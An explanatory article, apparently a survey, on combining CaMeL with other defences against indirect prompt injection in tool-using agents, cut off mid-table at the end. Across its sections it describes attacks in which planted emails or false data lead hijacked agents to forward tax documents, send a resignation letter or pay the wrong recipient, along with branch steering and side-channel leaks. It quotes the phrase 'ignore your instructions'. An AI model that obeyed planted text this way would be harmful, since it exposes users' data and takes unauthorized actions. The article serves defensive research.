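# Combining defences that replace a tool-using agent's planner with other security controls

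## The agent loop and the places where a control can attach

A tool-using AI agent is a large language model joined to an ordinary program, often called the harness, that runs tools for it, such as those that read a mailbox or send a payment. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, who can put instructions in it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and security researchers have built many controls against it. A control is any mechanism that inspects, changes, limits or blocks what an agent reads or does. Most controls add a check around the agent without changing how it works. A few defences, such as CaMeL (2025), replace the agent's planner, produce their own plan and run the tools themselves. An operator who adopts one of these must still decide whether to keep the detectors and gates that guarded the old agent, and that decision depends first on where each one attaches.

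### One email task, step by step

A tool-using agent runs in a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call.

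*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a paper on screening tool results, writes the same cycle in symbols. At step *t*, the agent proposes a call *c<sub>t</sub>* based on the user's request *u* and the history *h<sub>t</sub>*. The environment executes the call and returns an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, which joins the history, so each call depends on every observation before it. A whole run is the sequence (*u*, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c<sub>T</sub>*, *o<sub>T</sub>*, *a<sub>T</sub>*), where *a<sub>T</sub>* is the final reply or a consequential action.

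Take a user who asks an agent to go through the unread emails and summarise the key points. With invented tool names, a clean run looks like this:

1. The harness puts the request into the prompt.
2. The model proposes the call `read_unread_emails()`.
3. The harness runs the call, gets five emails back and appends their text to the prompt.
4. The model, now reading the request and the five emails together, writes the summary, and the loop ends.

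Suppose one of the five emails tells the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. Steps 1 to 3 run as before. At step 4 the model may propose `forward_email(...)` with the attacker's address, and a bare harness will run that call because it has the same form as a legitimate call and comes from the same model. The tax-document case is a hypothetical from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which also reports an exploit that OpenAI's automated attacker found against the company's browser agent. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

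Real attacks have become subtler than "ignore your instructions". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but includes a passing claim that the reader's assistant is fully authorised to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

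An attacker can misdirect an agent with false data alone, without injecting an instruction. In an example from Kariyappa and colleagues, a user wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant is rated 3.9 and a rival is rated 4.5, but the attacker uses the descriptive tags on its own listing to claim a platform rating of 4.9. The agent treats this rating as true and orders from the attacker. A guardrail on the agent's actions blocks the order when the tags contain an explicit command to order there, but approves the same order when they contain only the false rating, because the order then looks justified.

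*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, names two attacker aims that recur throughout this field. *Action injection* adds a call the task never needed, such as forwarding the tax documents. This changes the agent's control flow, meaning which tools it calls and in what order. *Action deflection* alters a call the task did need, such as by changing the recipient of a payment. It can leave the control flow intact and corrupt only the data flow, meaning the values passed into the calls. A defence that is very strong against one of these aims may do little against the other.

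According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), all these attacks exploit the way the loop interleaves planning with untrusted observations. The model reads untrusted text before deciding what to do next, and its decision depends partly on that text.

### Four channels and the usual controls on them

In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) observe that every value that matters for safety enters the harness through one of two channels, the user request or a tool result, and leaves through one of two others, a tool call or the final reply. They model the reply as a call to a special tool named "done", whose argument is the text the user will see, so that a single mechanism can check both exits. In the email task, the attacker can write only to the tool-result channel, and the documents leave through the tool-call channel.

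Several well-known controls act on tool results. The simplest repeats the user's request after each result, or both before and after it (called sandwiching), to keep the model on task. Spotlighting marks each result as untrusted by wrapping it in delimiters and adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the delimited text is data. Neither control judges the content or blocks anything. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) evaluates agent defences against the classical criteria for an operating system's security monitor. It argues that rules placed in the model's input inherently fail, because the model might not follow them and the injected text shares that input.

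A detector is a classifier or a second model that reads a tool result and flags a likely injection. Designs differ in what happens next. The detector tested in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aborts the whole run, PromptArmor deletes the flagged span, and DataSentinel replaces the entire result with a placeholder. OpenAI reports that such classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks like the restructuring email, because recognising one amounts to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

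Tool filters and tool-call gates act on the tool-call channel. Before the model sees any untrusted data, a tool filter has it choose the tools the task requires, then disables the rest. For an email summary, the filter would keep the tool that reads email and disable the one that sends it. A tool-call gate acts later in the cycle. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes one that checks the proposed tool name and arguments before the agent dispatches the call. The gate may be a table of rules, another model or a person. OpenAI's browser agent, for example, is designed to ask the user for confirmation before it sends an email. A gate's weakness is that a harmful call can look harmless. Summers and colleagues give the example of `buy(ProductID=p2)`, which doesn't show that p2 came from an advertisement in an email rather than from the user's order history.

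Reply checks inspect text before it reaches the user. The familiar form is a data-loss filter, which *Cordon* (2026) rates as able to catch literal leaks but fragile once the agent has summarised or encoded the secret. Links can also leak data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the full address to the website, which commonly logs it, so requesting an address that contains private data leaks that data. OpenAI's Safe Url tries to detect when such a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, and then either asks the user or blocks the request. It also covers the agent's own page visits, so it belongs partly to the tool-call channel.

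The user request gets the least attention because most of this work trusts the user. It still matters because it's the only input that a tool filter or a planner can safely work from.

Researchers mostly study these controls one at a time. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classifies 92 papers by when their main defence intervenes. In 72 of them (78.3%), it acts before the agent reasons over the content, and in the other 20 it acts afterwards. The survey counts each paper only once, so these figures don't show how many papers combine the two.

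### Four ways to attach a defence

The channel doesn't determine how a control connects to the agent. To run eight quite different defences on one agent runtime, Wang and colleagues use a loop with six hook stages where outside code can run: on the user's input, before each model call, after each model response, before each tool execution, after each tool execution, and on each observation. Several processors can register at the same stage and run in a fixed order. In this runtime, a defence attaches in one of four ways.

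| Form of attachment | Example | What the defence sees | How it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor on each observation | Spotlighting, PromptArmor | One tool result at a time | Wraps the text or deletes part of it |
| Set of processors over the whole run | DRIFT | The task, tool names, its own plan, each result | Blocks calls and deletes sentences |
| Replacement for the agent loop | CaMeL | The task (planner); tool outputs (a separate parser) | Runs a program written from the task |
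| Replacement for the model | Meta-SecAlign | Everything the agent sees | Behaves differently because of its training |

The first two forms depend on the agent loop. A processor on each observation must run after a tool returns a result and before the model receives it, and DRIFT's processors need access to the calls that the model proposes. Replacing the model requires just as little of the harness, because Meta-SecAlign registers no processor and the loop queries a model trained to keep external content separate from instructions.

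A *pipeline-owning defence* replaces the agent loop with its own planner and executes the tools itself. The new loop may not have a stage that matches each hook in the old one, and even if it does, the same text may not pass through that stage.

AgentDojo lets developers build an agent from separate components or supply it as a single block. Its example of a guarded agent loops over a tool executor, an injection detector and the model, so the detector checks each tool result before the model reads it. But AgentDojo also accepts any agent that provides a single function taking the user's instructions, the tools and the state of the environment. A defence that controls the whole pipeline can be added through that function, and its developer decides whether to include a place for the detector.

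### AgentDojo and the two basic measures

Wang and colleagues call AgentDojo the most popular benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank). Debenedetti and colleagues pair these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. In one workspace case, the user asks how many appointments there are today, and the attacker plants an instruction in the data to send a security code to the attacker's address. Ordinary code rather than a language model checks whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved, because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a model acting as judge.

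*Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. AgentDojo reports it both with and without an attack. *Attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Evaluating a defence requires both figures, because an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but no utility.

The original tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their absolute values are out of date, but they show how security and utility can conflict. The strongest attack succeeded in about 58% of cases with no defence, 8% with the detector and 7.5% with the tool filter. Utility under attack rose from 50% to 56% with the filter but fell to 21% with the detector, which raised many false alarms and aborted the run whenever it fired. Filtering tools cannot prevent an attack that needs only the tools required for the task, which was true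 in 17% of cases.

Attack success rates need to be compared carefully across papers because papers count success differently. Wang and colleagues count a success on a tool-call goal as soon as the agent *requests* the malicious call with the required arguments, whether or not the call runs. Read literally, this means that a gate that blocks the request afterwards does not lower the success rate. In Kariyappa and colleagues' noodle example, an attack on an agent with a guardrail succeeds only if the guardrail approves the order and the order goes through. When controls are stacked, this difference could determine whether the second layer appears to help.

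### Three questions about any combination

Whether the second control can be attached depends partly on which stages the pipeline has and partly on what content reaches them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, characterises a defence by, among other things, what it can observe, where it can intervene and what it must trust, and notes that a defence cannot reliably detect a failure outside its view. A detector might therefore have a suitable stage to attach to in a new pipeline but receive only a fragment of an email that it would previously have read whole.

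Combining defences could undermine the guarantees that each one offers alone. Some defences claim a property that follows from their design, such as *control-flow integrity*, which means that untrusted data cannot add steps to a plan made from trusted input. An added component could break this property by giving untrusted text a new route to the planner. A detector has only a measured rate of catching attacks under test conditions, and an added component could change the conditions so much that the rate no longer applies. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* describes a composition that fails although no single control malfunctions. A guard approves a request that carries a file of secrets because the request's destination is on the permitted list. A sandbox denies the direct route, but another component on the host then sends the same request along a path that the sandbox doesn't govern.

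A second control is worth adding only if it stops enough additional attacks to justify the false alarms, delay and model calls it adds. If two controls each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when the same attacks get past both. An attacker who knows the design will look for attacks that get past both. If each control also wrongly stops 5% of legitimate tasks, independently of the other, together they stop nearly 10%. These figures are only illustrative, but the same tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms applies wherever either control can halt the run. The second control also adds delay and model calls to every task, including the great majority that no one attacks. When the first control already rules out a class of attack by design, the second can help only against the attacks that remain.

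## How CaMeL takes over the loop and what happens to each control point

CaMeL prevents text written by strangers from adding tool calls to an agent's plan. It does this by taking apart the agent loop, which leaves some older controls with nowhere to attach. Much of its design responds to a weakness in the earlier proposal it builds on.

### The dual-model pattern and its weakness

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request and decides which tools to use. The *quarantined model* reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content but has no tools, so an injection that takes it over cannot make it send or delete anything. A third component, the controller, is ordinary software that runs the tools, passes material between the models and displays the answer.

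The privileged model must never read free text from the quarantined model, because that text could carry the injection. The controller therefore stores each piece of untrusted content under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

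Take the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", where the meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the name of the document. The researchers who built CaMeL used a version of this example, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces. Under the dual-model pattern it would run roughly like this:

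1. The privileged model asks for the latest meeting notes, and the controller stores them as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for Bob's address. The quarantined model looks for it in the notes, and the controller stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The quarantined model finds the document's name in the same way, and the controller stores it as `$VAR3`.
4. The controller fetches the document with that name and stores it as `$VAR4`.
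5. The privileged model asks the controller to send `$VAR4` to `$VAR2`.

Suppose an attacker can edit the shared notes. Adding an instruction to forward the user's tax documents achieves nothing, because only the quarantined model reads it. Adding a false statement that Bob has a new email address is more dangerous, because the quarantined model may return that address, and step 5 then sends the document to the attacker. The pattern stops action injection, since the agent still runs the same five steps in the same order, but it doesn't stop action deflection, which here changes the recipient.

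Willison conceded in 2025 that this was a flaw in his design and that it was new to him. How much the flaw matters depends on where a call's arguments come from. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a request to send today's schedule to "my boss John Doe". The planner fixes the recipient before it reads the calendar, so a malicious calendar entry can corrupt the body of the email but can't redirect it. The request about Bob has no such protection, because the agent must look up both the address and the document in text that an attacker may have edited.

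### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps the two models but replaces the controller with a custom interpreter, which runs the plan and records where each value came from.

Before any tool runs, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), this form excludes user-defined and recursive functions. With invented tool names, and following the sample that Willison gives for a similar request, the program for Bob might be:

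```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find Bob's email address in [notes]", output_schema=EmailStr)
doc_name = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the document Bob asked for in [notes]", output_schema=str)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="The document you asked for",
           attachment=document)
```

The interpreter then executes the program. It calls the notes tool itself and assigns the result to `notes`, without showing it to the privileged model. On the second line, it calls the quarantined model like a function, with a schema that requires the answer to have the form of an email address. The schema prevents the model from returning a paragraph of instructions as `address`, but it doesn't prevent the model from returning the attacker's address.

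CaMeL deals with that remaining problem by attaching labels, called *capabilities*, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds: *Sources*, which record where a value came from, and *Readers*, which record who may see it. A value computed from other values keeps their history, so `address` counts as untrusted because it came from the notes.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The check has to happen then because some labels depend on facts unknown when the model writes the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event, whose permitted readers include its invitees and whose description is trustworthy only if the user wrote it.

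The outcome for Bob depends on the operator's policy. In Willison's example, if the agent already knows and trusts the recipient, it may send an email without asking. Otherwise, it can ask the user to approve. The attacker's address would trigger that request, and so would Bob's real address unless he is already on the trusted list. Both addresses came from the same notes, so they carry the same labels, which record an address's source but can't show whether it is really Bob's.

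*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a different policy, which blocks an email if it contains private data that the recipient isn't allowed to read. This policy would stop the document from going to the attacker and let it go to Bob if he already had access. But if nobody had shared the document with Bob yet, the policy would block it, even though sharing it is the purpose of the request. If the attacker changed the document's name in the notes to that of another file Bob is allowed to read, the policy would let the wrong file through.

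### What the fixed plan guarantees

Under control-flow integrity, as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, the plan is a program fixed in advance that may contain branches. Untrusted data may influence which branch the agent takes, but it can't create a new one.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls an attack on this choice *branch steering*. If the plan for Bob were to search the user's contacts whenever the notes contained no address, the attacker could choose the agent's source by adding an address to the notes or removing one. CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo offer little room for this, with about five tool calls and four branches on average. The paper's plans for agents that operate a computer screen had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. An attacker could put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent would click it while following a legitimate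 branch for dismissing cookie notices.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimate how much protection the plan gives without the policies. AgentDojo's banking suite pairs 16 user tasks with nine attacks, making 144 combinations. In 97 of these, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so separating the two models is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, about a third, the program could already contain everything the attacker needs. These are the cases where the policies matter and a second control could too.

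Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on this suite. With policies on, every attack in a completed run failed. Most attacks still failed with policies off, even among the 47 harder combinations, where attacks on one model, MiMo-v2.5, succeeded in three of 141 runs. This result probably depends as much on the attacks as on CaMeL, since an attacker who knew the design would write text to make the quarantined model return a particular false value.

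They also found two qualifications to the claim that untrusted text cannot reach the plan. The first concerns errors. If the program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter sends the privileged model an error message and asks for another program. CaMeL censors these messages to limit what gets through, but Garby and colleagues point out that the censorship has no formal guarantee. The privileged model can therefore take another turn after the agent has read untrusted data, and that turn depends partly on what happened in the failed run.

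The other qualification is that a user's request can hand control to a document. In one banking task, the agent is asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model sometimes wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the program had a step for whatever the file requested. The agent still followed a plan made from trusted input, but the plan let the file's author choose the actions. Two attacks succeeded this way with policies turned off.

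### Fitting the usual controls around the new pipeline

An operator who adopts CaMeL may already have several controls on the old agent. We mostly have to infer what happens to them. *Kairos* (2026), for example, reports AgentDojo results for CaMeL, sandwiching and spotlighting, but as separate defences. The placements below follow from how CaMeL works and are not test results.

**Screening the user's request.** A filter on the request can stay where it is, because the request still arrives before any model runs. The filter matters more under CaMeL, because the privileged model builds the entire plan from that text.

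**Repeating the request.** In the old loop, the harness would append "Send Bob the document he requested" after the meeting notes, to keep the model on task when it chose its next call. In CaMeL, the privileged model has already chosen every call and never sees the notes, so there is usually no later planning step for the reminder to influence. CaMeL does call the privileged model again after an error, but the reminder is usually attached to a tool result, which CaMeL leaves out of the retry prompt. FIDES, a related design, calls its planner at every turn but hides the tool results from it, so a reminder would have little to counteract there either.

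The operator could instead remind the quarantined model of its task by repeating the narrow question ("Find Bob's email address") after the notes. That might make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the notes, but it would not protect against a plausible false address in them.

**Spotlighting.** Delimiters around untrusted text can help only a model that reads the text, so they too have to move to the quarantined model's prompt. They should go around the notes only when the interpreter inserts the notes into a prompt. If the operator instead wraps each result as it leaves the tool, the delimiters become part of the value that the program handles, and Bob could receive a document with markers in it. A model trained to separate data from instructions, such as Meta-SecAlign, could also take the quarantined role, where its training would be more useful than in a planner that reads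 only trusted text.

**Detectors on tool results.** A detector could be placed inside the interpreter to scan everything a tool returns, or just before the quarantined model to scan only the text that the model is about to read. In the fourth line of Bob's program, the interpreter fetches the document and attaches it without any model reading it. A detector inside the interpreter would still scan that document and could stop the task over a suspicious sentence that posed no risk to the agent. A detector just before the quarantined model would avoid this false alarm because it would not scan the document.

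In either position, the detector adds nothing to control-flow integrity, because the planner doesn't see the injected text. It can only reduce the number of false values. It might catch "ignore the notes and return this address", but "Bob's new address is" followed by the attacker's address contains no instruction for it to recognise. A detector is therefore most useful against data attacks that include explicit instructions and that CaMeL's policies would let through.

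The detector could also do harm in three ways. If the operator marks an untrusted value as trusted because the detector didn't flag it, CaMeL's policies become only as reliable as the detector. If the detector raises an error that quotes the suspicious passage, and the retry loop forwards the error, the attacker's words could reach the privileged model unless CaMeL's censorship also covers the detector's messages. Finally, the detector could reduce privacy. Willison points out that the company hosting the privileged model never sees the tool results, and that the quarantined model could run on the user's own machine. Using a detector hosted elsewhere would send the notes to an outside provider.

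**Tool filters.** A filter that disables the tools a task doesn't need is mostly redundant, since the interpreter already runs only what is in the program. It could still limit the damage from a badly written plan, such as the one with a branch for every tool. But for a request like "follow the instructions in this file", the filter has no better basis than the planner for deciding which tools to keep.

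**Tool-call gates.** In the old loop, a gate could check each proposed call in the model's output. CaMeL's privileged model outputs a program instead of individual calls, so the gate has to sit between the interpreter and the tool. There it receives `send_email` with an actual address and attachment. Gates that need only the tool's name and arguments, such as a list of approved recipients or a limit on payments, would work as before.

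Some gates also need access to tool results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) tested Progent, a gate that checks tool names and arguments against a set of rules, in a configuration where a language model may also loosen those rules after reading tool results. That model would need access to results that CaMeL normally keeps inside the interpreter, and using it would give untrusted text some influence over what the gate allows.

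A simple gate has less information than CaMeL's own policies because it has no record of where the arguments came from. It can still help because it doesn't rely on CaMeL's trust labels, which can be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a string, CaMeL's interpreter treated the result as trusted. If Bob's program had built the recipient field that way, a policy requiring a trusted recipient could have approved the attacker's address. A gate with its own list of allowed recipients would have refused it.

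If a control beneath the interpreter refuses a call and the refusal reaches the retry loop as an error, the privileged model may write a new program that starts again from the beginning. Restarting is harmless in Bob's task, where the earlier steps only read data, but a task that makes two payments could repeat the first after the gate blocks the second. The operator therefore has to decide whether a refusal ends the task.

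**Reply checks.** The reply still leaves the system at a single point, so a check there can stay in place and serve the same purpose. The check must run after the system has filled in the variables, because the privileged model may have written only "I sent Bob [doc_name]", and the attacker may have chosen the name.

The table gives the likely outcome for each control. It is reasoning from CaMeL's architecture, and none of its rows reports a measurement.

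| Control | Place around CaMeL | Outcome | What it could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen on the user's request | Before the privileged model | Keeps its place | Catches hostile text that the user pasted in |
| Repeating the request | No planner turn after a tool result | Loses its original purpose | A reminder to the quarantined model, at most |
| Spotlighting | The quarantined model's prompt | Moves | Possibly fewer false values |
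| Detector on tool results | Before the quarantined model, or inside the interpreter | Moves | Possibly fewer false values; nothing for control-flow integrity |
| Tool filter | Before the privileged model | Mostly redundant | Some limit on badly written plans |
| Gate that needs only the call and its arguments | Between the interpreter and the tools | Moves, and works as before | A check that doesn't depend on CaMeL's labels |
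| Gate that needs the conversation or tool results | No ready-made place | Needs redesign | Depends on what the interpreter reveals to it |
| Reply check | After the system fills in the variables | Keeps its place | Catches some harmful links and misleading text |

### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

A second control is most valuable where CaMeL offers no protection. *SoK* lists several such gaps: CaMeL assumes that the user's query is trustworthy and that the policies are correct, and it leaves side channels open.

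The assumption about the user fails most easily when the user pastes in untrusted content. In 2023, Willison warned that his pattern "isn't going to work at all" if an attacker can trick users into doing this. CaMeL has the same problem. If the user pastes an email that claims to be from Bob into the request, the privileged model reads it while writing the plan, so the email can influence the plan. CaMeL also labels values from the user as trusted, so an address in the pasted email could pass a policy that would have flagged the same address in the notes. For this reason, Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose screening the initial request.

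CaMeL also does little about text that affects only the person who reads it. Narisetty and colleagues report that its designers explicitly excluded this kind of harm from their goals. If the user asks for a summary of the meeting notes instead of sending a document, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the attacker can influence every sentence. The summary might tell the user to forward a file to an outside address, and if the user did so, no policy would run because there would be no tool call.

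A reply check is the obvious candidate here, though lies are hard to recognise. Willison is generally sceptical of using AI to catch injections, and argues that a 99% success rate is a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. But he made a possible exception for a model that warns users when a reply seems to be trying to trick them into copying their data somewhere. A false warning does little damage, since it doesn't stop the task.

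Side channels leak information without passing it to a tool directly. Suppose the program looks up a web page for every action item in the private meeting notes. Even if no request contains anything private, the website's owner can count the requests and learn how many items there were. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels, one of which reveals a secret through whether the program raises an error.

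Garby and colleagues show a subtler leak. A program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then later sets it to false unless the user's bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the later assignment runs. For a rich user it doesn't run, so `rich` stays true and public, and the program can send an email that reveals the balance is above the threshold. The retry loop makes such leaks worse because each new attempt can reveal another bit. The common add-on controls offer little help, since the calls are ordinary and the text contains nothing suspicious for a detector to flag, so the leak has to be fixed in the interpreter.

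Some attacks involve no error in CaMeL. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent does what the user asked with the data it has. Garby and colleagues argue that systems that track the origin of data, as CaMeL does, can stop this only by blocking every payment based on the file, including honest ones. To block only the malicious payment, a detector or a person who confirms payments would have to judge whether the file's contents look suspicious.

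An operator has to write and maintain the policies, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. *SoK* notes that even policies that are sensible individually can combine badly. One might let the agent copy Bob's document into a shared folder, and another might let it send the folder's link to anyone who attended the meeting. Together they could expose a document that neither would let the agent send directly.

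Strict policies avoid some of these mistakes but block more legitimate work. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacks, CaMeL and their own checker each blocked 17. Tallam and Miller give a 2025 completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues cite 77% under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. These two CaMeL figures may differ because of the models or test conditions. Later reruns have produced much lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026), for example, reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks with no attack.

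Operators therefore have a reason to loosen the policies and rely on a detector or a confirmation prompt to catch the attacks that the stricter policies would have blocked. For Bob's document, the system would accept an address from the notes unless it looked wrong. The detector would then have to recognise a false address in an ordinary sentence, the kind of attack it is least likely to catch, and the user would have to notice it among many other approval requests.

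## Running CaMeL beside other defences in shared test harnesses

Researchers who compare defences usually build one test harness, a program that runs agents through a benchmark's tasks and scores them, and plug each defence into it. Building the harness therefore also shows whether CaMeL fits an interface designed for other controls. Spotlighting or a detector can be a small wrapper around the shared agent loop. CaMeL had to replace the agent in one harness and needed its own live runs in another. A third team left CaMeL out of one of their two comparisons.

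### What each team had to change

METAPI was the most flexible harness for CaMeL because it lets a defence replace the whole agent loop. Wang and colleagues wrote a bridge that lets CaMeL's interpreter call the benchmark's real tools. They kept CaMeL's default policy engine, which allows every call, and did not enable a policy they had for one of the benchmarks, so CaMeL blocked no calls in these tests. Any protection came from keeping tool results away from the planner, and the results therefore leave out the policy checks that an operator would also install.

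Even with this freedom, CaMeL ran on only two of METAPI's three benchmarks: AppWorld, where a personal assistant operates nine consumer apps, and Terminal-Bench, where the agent works through a command line. It was incompatible with VitaBench, where a language model plays a customer who talks to the agent, probably because a VitaBench agent starts with only the customer's opening message and learns the rest by asking. A planner that writes its whole program from the first message cannot use the customer's later answers.

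*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses automated search to improve agent harnesses and compares the results with published defences. CaMeL's official code ran on AgentDyn, a benchmark that extends AgentDojo's tool environments, after a change only to the model name. The paper left CaMeL out of its comparison on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 cases and 349 simulated environments. There, a defence had to be a package that receives the conversation, the tool descriptions and access to one model, and returns the next message, while the test runner makes the tool calls. The paper concluded that this interface could not represent CaMeL's interpreter and policies faithfully "without replacing the core defense".

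An engineer could probably write an adapter that holds CaMeL's program between turns and releases one tool call at a time. But the interpreter would still need a description of the structure of every tool's output, and someone would have to write policies for 349 environments. ROPE, which checks where sensitive arguments come from, posed a similar problem. The same team left it out because it would have needed a new list of sensitive parameters covering every environment. The team did include Progent, DRIFT and MELON, although it had to rebuild parts of them.

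### Why a recording can't test CaMeL

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) could test Progent on recorded tool calls but had to run CaMeL live. Agent-Sentry is a gate that learns from past runs what an agent's legitimate tool calls look like. Its evaluation records a set of runs once, then presents the recorded calls to each defence in their original order and notes which ones it allows. This avoids rerunning the agent for each defence and ensures that every defence tested this way judges the same calls.

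A gate's decision depends on the proposed call *c<sub>t</sub>* and sometimes on the history *h<sub>t</sub>*. A recording can supply both, so a gate with fixed rules makes the same decisions as it would live until it first refuses a call. A live agent would then see an error and might try something else. CaMeL takes the user's request and produces its own calls, so it doesn't use *c<sub>t</sub>* as an input.

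Suppose a recording of the task about Bob's document shows an ordinary agent reading the meeting notes, searching the mailbox for Bob's address and sending an attachment. CaMeL's program might instead take the address from the notes and fetch the document by name. The recording has no result for that fetch and no output from a quarantined model, and its mailbox result is for a search CaMeL never made. If the recorded agent then forwarded the user's tax documents, it was because its planner had read the injection. CaMeL's planner wouldn't have read it, so the recorded call is no evidence of what CaMeL would do.

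CaMeL's policies can't be replayed on a recording of another agent, even though they check one tool call at a time. The checks depend on labels that CaMeL's interpreter attaches while computing each value, and the recording has no such labels.

METAPI runs every defence live from the first step but still has a milder version of this problem. It uses a run of the ordinary agent to choose where to plant each attack. During the test, it inserts the attack into the first tool result that contains a particular piece of text. If CaMeL's program never fetches a result containing that text, METAPI never inserts the attack.

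The replay problem also matters to an operator who wants to keep a learned gate between CaMeL's interpreter and the tools. Agent-Sentry's classifier uses features such as the number of retrievals before an action and the tools that supplied its arguments, and CaMeL's programs would probably produce different patterns from those it learned. Even a much smaller change affects the classifier. When Sequeira and colleagues trained it on their own large set of runs, it allowed 96.4% of legitimate held-out runs from that set but only 64.4% of legitimate runs on the original benchmark tasks, with the same agents and tools. An operator would therefore need to retrain such a gate on runs of CaMeL. The combination might still have one advantage, because Agent-Sentry relies on the model to report where each argument came from, and CaMeL's interpreter could supply a more reliable record.

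### What the comparisons measured

On AppWorld, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, the undefended agent scored 82.5% on utility without attacks, while CaMeL scored 33.7% and used 2.3 times as many tokens. On Terminal-Bench, CaMeL reduced utility from 82.2% to zero. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to make a failing regression model converge. An ordinary agent solved it by reading the source file, running experiments and rewriting the code. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before seeing the source file or any experiment results. CaMeL's quarantined model could read the code and suggest a fix, but couldn't run the experiments.

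No attack on CaMeL succeeded, whereas attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 50.0% of the time on AppWorld and 44.4% on Terminal-Bench. CaMeL's zeros are much weaker evidence than they look, because 28 of the 48 AppWorld attacks and all 45 Terminal-Bench attacks never reached the point where the agent would read them. The Terminal-Bench result is therefore no evidence of resistance. The bridge could also pass CaMeL the original structured result instead of the altered text, so some of the remaining 20 AppWorld attacks may have gone unread too. Even if CaMeL read and resisted all 20, and the attacks were independent, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

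The benchmark in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks and 560 security cases in shopping, GitHub and daily-life settings. Its tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.5 or Llama 3.3 70B, and no attack succeeded. *Evolution Under Fire* reproduced both results with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which completed 27 and 41 of the 60 tasks, respectively, without a defence.

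A broken installation could produce the same zeros, but that is less likely because CaMeL completed 13 of 28 tasks with each model when the benchmark presented the attackers' goals as the user's own requests. So it could operate the tools when the request itself specified what to do.

The table sets CaMeL beside its rivals in two of these comparisons. The utility figures come from runs without attacks.

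| Defence | Utility, AppWorld (METAPI) | Attack success, AppWorld | Utility, AgentDyn with GPT-4o | Attack success, AgentDyn with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.5% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Sandwiching | 73.6% | 20.8% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
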